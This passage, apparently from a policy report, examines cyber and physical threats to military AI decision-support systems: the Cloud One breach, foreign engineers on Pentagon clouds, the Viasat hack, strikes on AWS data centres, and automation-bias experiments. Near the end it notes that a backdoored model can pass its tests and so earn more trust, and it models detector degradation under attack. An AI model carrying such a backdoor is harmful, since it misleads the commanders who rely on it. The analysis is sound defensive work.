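The Air Force has told reporters only that it "does not comment" on the security or status of specific systems. It gave the same statement a week later, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment to DefenseScoop, and the other three providers did not reply.

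If AP's date is right, the hackers had access for roughly seven to ten months before anyone noticed. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force chief software officer, told DefenseScoop that the service should detect an intrusion within minutes and had "no way to even track the incident properly". He left in 2021 and has criticised the Air Force since, so he may not know what monitoring it had in 2026. But the long delay supports his complaint and makes the assurance about mission-critical systems harder to accept without seeing the logs. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to break in, but such a figure can include only the attempts that defenders notice.

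Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, doubts that the breach was harmless even if AP's source is correct, since personnel and logistics data are useful to an adversary. That seems right, because an adversary could use records of munitions and spare parts to work out which units are preparing to fight and how long they could keep going. Rajic and Chaillan think the hackers probably did not need AI for this kind of attack.

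None of the reports says that Maven or any other AI-DSS runs on Cloud One, but such a system could still rely on the platform's data. For example, software that recommends which base should supply a squadron needs to know how many missiles each base has. If an intruder changed those numbers, the software could give bad advice even if the model was intact. Nobody has reported such a change at Cloud One.

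### Engineers in China

An adversary may not have to break into a military cloud if the people who maintain it live where the adversary can pressure them. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025), published by ProPublica in July 2025, revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Pentagon computer systems.

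The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft has large operations in China, India and the European Union, so it hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who carried out foreign engineers' instructions. In an example from ProPublica, an engineer who needs to update a firewall briefly describes the job to an escort, who copies the engineer's commands and pastes them into the government's cloud.

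This prevented the engineers from entering commands themselves, but it protected the system only if the escort could recognise a harmful command. Many escorts lacked the expertise to do so. Some were former military personnel who had little coding experience and earned barely more than the minimum wage. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script with a harmless name did something malicious, escorts "would have no idea". The material they handled was below the classified level but included data that directly supports military operations.

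Microsoft and the Pentagon's IT agency stressed that the foreign engineers had no direct access. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the scheme, said that audit logs and other safeguards left only minimal risk. Logs do help investigators afterwards, but only if whoever reads them can recognize a harmful command, and many escorts lacked that skill.

ProPublica found that the arrangement created an opportunity for espionage or sabotage, but did not report that China or anyone else had exploited it. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said that he and his colleagues "would love to have had access like that".

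Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, the plan states that screened staff escort "non-screened personnel", but it does not mention China or that these people could be foreigners working in other countries. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of the practice before ProPublica's reporting.

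Microsoft said in July that it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon clouds. ProPublica reported that in August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything into the code. Under new rules issued in September, escorts must understand the technology they are giving access to, and companies must log every command and the country of the engineer behind it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Dudley and Burke's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) reports that a ban on access from China and other adversarial countries became law in December.

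In July, Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain Pentagon systems, but the September rules permit staff from "non-adversarial countries", so the escort model continues in a narrower form. According to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025), the December law applies to people physically located in certain nations. A rule based on location is fairly easy to check, but it does not cover an engineer in a permitted country whose family lives in a prohibited one.

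### An Army prototype with no locked doors

In 2025 the US Army called a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) battlefield system a "black box". NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and the Army wants units at every level to run AI applications on it. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

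On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo that rated it "very high risk". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report, summarises the findings:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
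- It hosted applications from other companies that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

The first two problems make each other worse. Because the prototype did not separate its users, a thief who stole a supply clerk's account would have seen everything in the system, not just supply records, and investigators would have had no record of it. The vulnerability counts are less informative, because many flaws that scanners report cannot be exploited, and the Army had not yet checked most of these.

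Chiulli also blamed haste, writing in the memo that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and mitigating such problems. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may be true but does not address the memo's complaint about other companies' applications. Security reviews of prototypes are meant to find flaws, and there is no sign that an adversary got into this system. The memo shows that a system with these gaps reached soldiers for testing, but it does not cover the version they use now.

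That version has since grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether it had been compromised. The officials did not say what the investigators found. These are the Army's own descriptions, and no independent assessment of the current system is public.

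In July 2026, the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread across the force. *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a common data layer as central to the system, on which units can build with different applications. Until then, two divisions had been testing parallel versions, one led by Anduril and the other by Lockheed Martin. In June, the Army chose Anduril to lead the common layer and moved Lockheed into helping to install it (DefenseScoop, 2026). In October, it gave Anduril another contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (DefenseScoop, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026).

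One data layer is easier to inspect and patch than two, and it lets units share information without converting it. But as the Army extends the system, a flaw in Anduril's version that would once have affected only one of the two divisions could affect every unit that uses it. The flaw could also affect units through AI applications that other vendors wrote and secured well.

### When the supplier is in another country

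Cloud One's four providers and the contractors that ran it are all American. But many armed forces buy their clouds from foreign companies, and even American clouds depend on staff abroad. This reliance on foreign companies and staff makes intrusions harder to prevent and investigate.

Foreign law is one reason a supplier's staff can become a risk. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that people and companies in China could hardly refuse a request for help from the security services. An engineer there could therefore become a risk without choosing to. The CLOUD Act creates a milder version of the problem for allies that use American clouds. Some governments are trying to avoid this with sovereign clouds, which they or domestic companies control.

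Foreign staff remain part of the Pentagon's supply chain. When ProPublica reported on the letter of concern in August 2025, Microsoft engineers in India and the European Union were also working on Pentagon clouds. The company had also used engineers in China for other departments, including Justice and the Treasury. Amazon and Google would not say on the record whether they used escorts, and Oracle did not respond.

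The December 2025 defence act also bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and names the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A ban on a finished product is relatively simple to enforce, but it is much harder to establish who wrote each open-source package inside an American product, because contributors may live anywhere and need not use their real names.

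Responsibility becomes harder to trace as more organisations take part. In the escort scheme, an engineer in China wrote the command, an American often employed by a staffing company pasted it, and Microsoft ran the cloud. Kratos, an assessment firm, checked Microsoft's security, and a Pentagon agency accepted the security plan. Microsoft had hired and paid Kratos, as government rules require. ProPublica reported that a former official at the agency that houses the approval programme compared this arrangement to a restaurant paying for its own health inspector. Kratos "vehemently denies" that its approval is for sale.

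Government review does not always make up for what a paid assessor misses. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that federal evaluators in 2024 could not vouch for one of Microsoft's largest government clouds. The company had not fully explained how it protected data moving between servers, but the government approved the product anyway. The defence act now sets deadlines for Pentagon officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems. The deadlines may get useful software approved sooner, but they could also make it harder for an official like Chiulli to hold a system back.

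Even within one country, a change of contractor can make it unclear who should have noticed an intruder. Reuters reported that Leidos replaced SAIC as Cloud One's main contractor in 2025, but a Leidos spokesperson quoted by DefenseScoop said it happened in May, apparently of 2026. If the later date is right and the hackers entered early that year, they got in while SAIC ran the platform and were still there when Leidos took over. Leidos referred questions to the Air Force, which is not answering them.

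Borders would slow such an investigation further. Suppose a European defence ministry finds a strange administrator account in its logistics software. An American company runs the cloud, an Indian subcontractor provides night-time support, and the account first logged in through a server in Singapore. The ministry can examine its own records at once, but it needs the cloud provider to share the control plane's logs and the subcontractor to say who was on duty. It probably also has to make a formal request to Singapore for access to the server. Many companies delete detailed logs after a few months, so some of the evidence may be gone before the last request succeeds. Meanwhile, the ministry has to decide whether to keep using software that an enemy may have altered or to shut it down and plan its supplies by hand.

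## What happens when satellites, cables and data centres abroad are attacked?

An enemy can stop an armed force from using its software without tampering with the software itself, by cutting the links that carry its data or wrecking the data centre that runs it. Hackers disabled a satellite internet network in 2022, and Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in 2026. No public evidence shows that either attack interrupted an AI decision-support system, so any effect on such a system has to be inferred from the other services that failed.

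### Losing the data, the model or the orders

Suppose a brigade headquarters uses an AI-DSS that runs in a data centre in another country. Drone images reach the data centre by satellite, the headquarters connects to it by cable, and orders go to units over a second satellite network. The staff lose different things depending on which part fails.

| What fails | What the staff lose | What they may see |
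|---|---|---|
| The link from the drones | Fresh data | A normal map with old positions on it |
| The cable to the data centre | Access to the model and the stored records | An error message, or a copy saved on a local computer |
| The data centre itself | The same, and perhaps the records for good | The same, until a copy elsewhere takes over |
| The link to the units | The means to send orders | An up-to-date map, and orders that nobody acknowledges |

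When a system stops, the staff at least know about it and can turn to radios and paper maps. A system that continues on stale data is harder to notice. Engineers often design software this way on purpose, because an hour-old map is usually better than a blank one. That is true for bridges and buildings, but much less so for vehicles. If a lorry can travel at speed *v* and the last report of it is *t* hours old, it could be anywhere in an area of

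*A* = π(*vt*)²

A lorry travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of 314 square kilometres 15 minutes after its last reported position. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres, 16 times as large. Roads and rivers make the real area smaller, but the map may still show the lorry as a single point.

A partial failure can be even more confusing. If satellite images keep arriving but intercepted calls do not, fusion software may treat the missing calls as silence and report that an enemy unit has left.

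Kong, a civilian company whose software manages the traffic between other programs, kept its Middle East service running on old data during an outage. The service ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records that engineers restored a read-only version a day after the first errors. Customers could download their existing settings but not change them, and their traffic kept flowing under those settings. Usage data ran several hours late. Changes to users' permissions were also delayed, and engineers later capped that delay at 15 minutes. In a military system, a similar delay could leave a captured account working after an administrator had cancelled it.

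### The Viasat attack

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides internet access across Europe and the Middle East. The American company Viasat bought it in 2021, but on the day of the attack an Italian firm, Skylogic, still ran the ground network on Viasat's behalf. Skylogic belongs to Eutelsat, the satellite's previous operator. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) and a talk that the company gave with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023) describes, allow a fairly detailed reconstruction:

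1. At about 5 p.m. on 23 February 2022, hackers tried to log in to a virtual private network (VPN) at a management centre in Turin. Administrators used it to reach the network remotely. The hackers failed several times and then got in.
2. They moved to management servers that showed, among other things, how many modems were online.
3. A few hours later they reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems.
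4. At about 03:02 UTC on 24 February, or 05:02 in Kyiv, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic. This made it hard for other modems to stay connected.
5. Around the same time, modems began to drop off the network. From about 04:15 UTC, large numbers across Europe disappeared within 45 minutes, because the hackers had sent them commands that overwrote essential data in their memory.

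The modems carried out the commands because they came through the channel that the operator used to manage them. As in an attack on a cloud's control plane, the intruders didn't have to break into each device. Viasat at first described only "legitimate, targeted management commands". In *AcidRain*, Guerrero-Saade and van Amerongen (2022) doubted that ordinary commands could do so much damage and suggested that the hackers had used them to run a wiper, a program that erases a device's storage. Viasat then confirmed this.

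The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline, including most of the active modems in Ukraine on the affected part of the network. Thousands never worked again. Viasat said a factory reset could restore the modems, although it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said they "had to go back to the factory to be swapped out", according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Whether a modem needed a reset or a replacement would hardly have mattered to a unit in the field.

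In central Europe, the manufacturer Enercon lost its normal remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running, and Enercon said in a statement carried by evwind.es that they would operate in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. A turbine can safely continue without a link because it measures the wind itself, but a ranked list of targets cannot update itself that way. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* reports that many of the wind farms had no backup connection, so Enercon had to replace hardware or switch to mobile networks.

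Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack on 10 May 2022. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022) calls Russian responsibility "almost certain" and says the main target was believed to be the Ukrainian military. In 2022 Viasat said a misconfiguration had let the hackers through the VPN. But a year later its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said the company still did not know how they had first gained access and had considered whether an insider was involved.

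### Did the attack hurt Ukraine's army?

Viasat was a communications provider, and none of these accounts mentions an attack on an AI system. The attack is relevant because an AI-DSS relying on such a link would have lost its data feed. Even leaving AI aside, it is disputed whether losing the link damaged Ukraine's defence.

MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) reports that the hack caused an immediate and significant loss of communication for the Ukrainian army, which used Viasat for command and control. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, seemed to agree in March 2022, when he spoke of "a really huge loss in communications". He later said in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that journalists had misunderstood him. He said the army used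 satellite internet only as a backup and kept its forces coordinated through land lines.

Critics replied that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed the backup if Russian jamming had already silenced their radios. A person who had worked with the Ukrainian military countered that it owned too few Viasat terminals for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phones kept working.

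Viasat says that the attack did not affect the government users it managed directly, but it may still have affected Ukrainian military and police units. Government contracts that Reuters reviewed show that KA-SAT served such units, which may have bought ordinary subscriptions from a distributor.

Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, quotes one expert who called the attack perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history and another who said it gave Russia no military advantage. He thinks it plausibly made front-line communications worse, but says nobody has confirmed this. He adds that Ukraine had reason to sound upbeat and that Viasat had reason to play down the damage. Zhora's account seems more convincing for headquarters, which can use land lines, than for units on the move. Public evidence shows that the attack caused a large outage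 and had a military purpose, but not that it made Ukraine lose a position or delayed an order.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power supply, so a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. AWS had three zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and three in Bahrain.

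On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israeli campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE. A third drone landed near a site in Bahrain. Most accounts date all three strikes to 1 March, but AWS first logged the Bahrain fault early the next morning. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status messages, lists structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

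Two of AWS's three zones in the UAE were badly impaired. The third was not physically damaged, but some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the other two. The faults affected storage, databases and the console customers use to manage their systems. AWS advised customers to move their data out of the region while the tools for doing so were unreliable.

Systems failed at payment firms and banks, including Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. The taxi and delivery platform Careem was fully restored after 48 hours, according to *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026). Kong appears from its log to have moved its service from the UAE to Bahrain in the first days of March. A month later it announced an indefinite outage, because Bahrain was within range of the same enemy.

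A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database company MongoDB told customers that they could neither move their Bahrain databases nor restore them from backups there. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), but the region had by then been offline for about three months.

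On 2 March, AWS expected the Bahrain repairs to take "at least a day". *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its redundancy could withstand. Most customers had already moved, many of them using backups. An availability attack can therefore do permanent harm. If a military had kept its only archive of labelled drone footage in one of those places, it could have lost the ability to retrain its detectors.

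### Were the data centres supporting the war?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means that Iran did not know what part the site played in that work.

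The US military uses AWS, and Claude ran on it for some intelligence work. But Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, writes that outsiders do not know whether the strikes affected American military computing, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. In April, *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise found no public information that could establish whether these data centres were contributing directly to military operations. A contract with AWS does not show which building holds the data, and a classified American system could run entirely in the United States. Whether such a site is a lawful target depends partly on how it was being used.

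These attacks were physical, but they show a risk of shared hosting. An enemy may attack a cloud because it believes the cloud serves an armed force. Banks and taxi drivers that rely on the same computers would then lose service, even if the enemy was wrong.

A cyberattack could have similar effects. In April 2024, Ukrainian hackers working with the country's security service took down OwenCloud.ru, a Russian data centre. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025), citing the Kyiv Independent, reports that the hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data and disrupted the Russian military as well as aerospace, energy and telecommunications companies. This account comes from one side in a war and gives no figure for how much of the data was backed up.

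A cyberattack on a data centre usually leaves the building and its chips intact, so a customer with a clean backup may recover in days rather than months. But an intruder in the control plane, the software used to manage cloud resources, could delete backups in several regions at once, including regions beyond the range of drones.

Large cloud companies can often move work between regions, which is the main reason the Gulf outages did not last longer for most customers. The Lowy Institute argues that this advantage disappears when governments have built classified systems deeply into particular commercial sites. Such a system can run only where the building, staff and network have the right approvals, so spare computers elsewhere are little help if only one site is approved. Moving data abroad for safety also creates legal problems and extra costs.

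### Cut cables

Submarine cables carry most data between continents. A ship can cut one by dragging its anchor across the seabed, which makes sabotage hard to distinguish from an accident. Rough lists breaks in the Baltic in 2023 and 2024 in which Russian and possibly Chinese ships are suspected. In 2025, Sweden seized a vessel after a break in a cable to Latvia, but Swedish prosecutors later concluded that the break was an accident. Taiwan detained the *Hongtai* the same year over damage to cables serving the Penghu islands.

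Cutting one cable rarely isolates a country that has several, because network equipment reroutes the traffic. The detour itself adds little delay. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an extra 10,000 kilometres adds a twentieth of a second in each direction, which a person reading a list of targets would not notice.

Capacity is the bigger problem. Suppose four equal cables each run at 60% of capacity, so that together they carry 2.4 cables' worth of data:

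- After one cut, the other three run at 2.4 ÷ 3 = 80%.
- After two cuts, the last two would have to run at 2.4 ÷ 2 = 120%, so a sixth of the traffic does not fit.

Text messages and short orders would still get through if operators gave them priority. Drone video and satellite images are far larger and would be the first to arrive late or not at all. An AI-DSS that relies on them would be working from old images while its chat windows and menus responded normally.

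Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most data between Europe, Asia and Africa. One was cut in 2025, according to the Lowy Institute. In March 2026, Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz and the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were renewing threats in the Red Sea. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network company Kentik, said that closing both routes at once would be "a globally disruptive event" and that he knew of no precedent.

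Cable repairs can be slow even in peacetime. After an earthquake near Taiwan broke several cables in 2006, repairs took 49 days. A repair ship has to stay in one place while its crew lifts and joins the cable, so a shipping company might refuse to send one into a war zone. None of the sources links a cable break to the failure of a military decision system.

### One satellite operator

Ukraine turned to SpaceX's Starlink within days of the Viasat attack, and the network has kept Ukrainian units connected through years of war. Its thousands of satellites are hard to destroy or jam all at once, but they all depend on one operator and its software.

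On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, blamed internal software that runs the core network. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service had gone down along the entire front and crews had flown combat missions without their video feeds. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Reuters the outage showed the risk of relying on the cloud to command units. Brovdi reported another failure along the front on 15 September, which began to clear after about half an hour.

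These outages were caused by faults rather than attacks, but they are the closest public evidence of how losing a link affects a military that depends on digital maps and shared video, because they happened while the users were fighting. A unit that reaches Ukraine's Delta map through Starlink would have had only the data saved on its tablets. That data could quickly go out of date, since a lorry travelling at 40 km/h could cover 100 kilometres in two and a half hours.

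The owner can also withdraw the service. Elon Musk refused to activate Starlink around Crimea, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. According to its sources, surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units that used Starlink for aiming struggled to hit their targets. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. To troops at the front, a software fault, a cyberattack and an owner's decision would look the same at first, although each calls for a different response.

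### How a failure crosses borders

Failures spread between countries most directly when one management system controls equipment in many of them. In the Viasat attack, hackers entered the network through Turin and disabled modems in Ukraine, Germany and elsewhere. They may have meant to disable only the Ukrainian ones. Colaluca said the attackers "had specific targets in mind" and later concentrated on particular terminals, but the affected part of the network also served civilians across Europe.

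Failures can also spread when a service in one place relies on another elsewhere. Within the UAE, this is how the undamaged zone was affected. A shared login service could spread a failure across a border if, for example, a program in Germany checked its users' passwords against a server in Bahrain.

An attack on data centres in one region can also cause shortages in others as customers move their work. AWS advised users in the Gulf to consider regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. When many organisations take that advice in the same week, they compete for the same spare computers, and chips for running AI models are scarce. There are no reports that this happened in March 2026, but a military that planned to rent extra capacity in an emergency might find that other customers, such as banks, had already taken it.

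Organisations often discover these connections only after something breaks. Colaluca said that Viasat had not known a large wind farm depended on its service. The company sold through distributors, so it had no direct contact with many of the people whose modems had failed, almost all of whom were on another continent. Governments and security services he had never dealt with were asking for hourly updates. Like the wind farm, a defence ministry could have a contract that names its internet provider but not the satellite company behind it or the management centre in a third country.

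## How do these attacks make decisions worse?

A false label, a planted report or a dead link does its damage through what people do next. An analyst may catch the error, and then the attack has cost a few minutes. Or a commander may act on it. A bad result does not prove that a decision was bad, since a commander who approves only entries that are 95% certain will still be wrong about one in 20 of them. It makes more sense to judge a decision by what went into it:

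- Accuracy: the facts behind the decision are true.
- Timeliness: it comes while it can still make a difference.
- Calibrated confidence: people are as sure as the evidence warrants. If a system marks 100 objects as "80% likely" to be launchers, about 80 of them should be launchers.
- Options considered: the staff have looked at the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing.

The attacks described so far could damage each of these.

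| What suffers | How an attack could cause it | What the staff would see |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A patch or an altered record makes a launcher look like a lorry | A normal list with a wrong entry |
| Timeliness | A flood of odd objects fills the review queue | A growing backlog |
| Calibrated confidence | An intruder alters three sources so that they agree | A high score |
| Options considered | A planted report says that a bridge is closed | A shorter list of routes |

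The staff would realize that something was wrong only from the backlog. The missing route is probably the hardest to notice, because a planner who believes the bridge is closed picks the best of the remaining routes, and the software's information about those is correct.

False confidence turns a sensible rule into a bad one. Suppose a commander considers a wrong strike four times as bad as a correct strike is good. If *p* is the chance that an entry is a real target, the value of approving it is

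*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4

This is zero when *p* is 0.8, so the commander approves only entries that score above 80%. An entry at 85% is worth 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. If an attack distorts the scores so that only 60% of the entries marked 85% are real, each is worth 0.60 − 1.60 = −1, but the commander still approves them because their scores are above 80%.

Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check suggestions from Lavender, a targeting system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that these reports were probably wrong and that Israel's use of the system reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, an attacker who shifted the scores could change who became a target while the commanders' rule stayed the same. A single scale is too crude for decisions about civilian lives, but any fixed threshold has this weakness.

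### A thousand objects

An example with invented numbers shows how an attack on a detector and the quality of human review together affect the results. The detector scans 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. Normally it finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 objects. Under attack it finds 60% and wrongly flags 10%. A careful reviewer then rejects 80% of the wrongly flagged objects, and a rushed one rejects 50%. For simplicity, both keep every real target the detector finds.

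| | Normal | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets nominated | 45 | 30 |
| Real targets missed | 5 | 20 |
| False nominations | about 48 | 95 |
| False nominations left after careful review | about 10 | 19 |
| False nominations left after rushed review | about 24 | about 48 |
| Share of approved entries that are real, careful review | 83% | 61% |
| Share of approved entries that are real, rushed review | 65% | 39% |

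Even without an attack, about half of the nominations are false, because there are 19 other objects for every target. The reviewer therefore does much of the work of making the list usable. The number of wrong entries that get through is

950 × (share wrongly flagged) × (share the reviewer lets through)

With a healthy detector and a careful reviewer, 950 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 9.5 errors remain. With an attack and a rushed reviewer, the number rises to 950 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 47.5. That is five times as many, because the attack doubles the errors and the rush multiplies them by 2.5.

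The attack can also cause the rush by lengthening the list from about 93 entries to 125. A team with three hours to review the list would then have less than a minute and a half for each entry, instead of almost two minutes.

Reviewing the list doesn't find the 20 targets that the detector missed. Someone would have to search the 875 objects that never reached the list to find them. The list would look ordinary, if a little long, and the extra length could also mean that the enemy was moving more vehicles that day.

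### How people use machine advice

People who check a machine's output can trust it too much or too little. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that answer. Researchers call such undue distrust algorithm aversion, the tendency to favour one's own judgment over a machine's advice when the advice is better.

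Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and saw only part of the aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI or to a human analyst, and described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation was right.

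Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the middle group's higher rate to overconfidence among people who know enough about AI to trust it but don't yet recognise its limits.

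The evidence for that explanation includes fairly few experts. Three-quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an AI background index that ran up to about 0.9, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The curve also shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was right. The share of changes that were improvements is a more direct measure of good judgment. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about half for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most.

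Participants did barely better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the results may not apply well to trained image analysts. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

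In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could work out the right answer. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that cadets would follow the AI 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

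Skill could explain part of the gap, since the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. But the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. They think West Point's training helps but say they cannot prove it. The timing also complicates the comparison, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common.

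The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests are sound, but a model with a backdoor can pass its tests, and users would then trust it more as well.

Several features of the experiment probably make over-trust look rarer than it would be in a targeting cell:

- Cadets had to name the aircraft before they saw any advice. An analyst who works through a ranked list sees the software's answer first.
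- The AI had no record of success. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Users would therefore be especially likely to trust a system that had worked well for a year before an enemy corrupted it.
- The survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers.

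On the other hand, a working analyst has experience, colleagues and other sources to consult, all of which the cadets lacked.

The test also covers only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. An attack that hides vehicles from a detector mainly causes omissions, so the experiment cannot show how cadets would cope with the 20 missed targets in the example above.

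### Evidence of distrust

Kahn and colleagues report much more distrust than over-trust. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9%, compared with 45.1% and 9.0% for the public. They conclude that whatever made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The 44.4% figure probably overstates distrust by a wide margin. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but they seem to have also included trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The cadets completed 2,360 trials. About 44% came with AI advice, and half of those were at the easier level. That gives about 519 trials, almost the same as the 516 used to calculate the published rates. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge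 that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The cadets' answers to the attitude questions are a clearer sign of caution. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public more people agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Yet the cadets were also more excited about AI and saw more uses for it. Earlier surveys that Kahn and colleagues cite similarly found that American military personnel trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use and supervise it.

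### When users stop trusting the system

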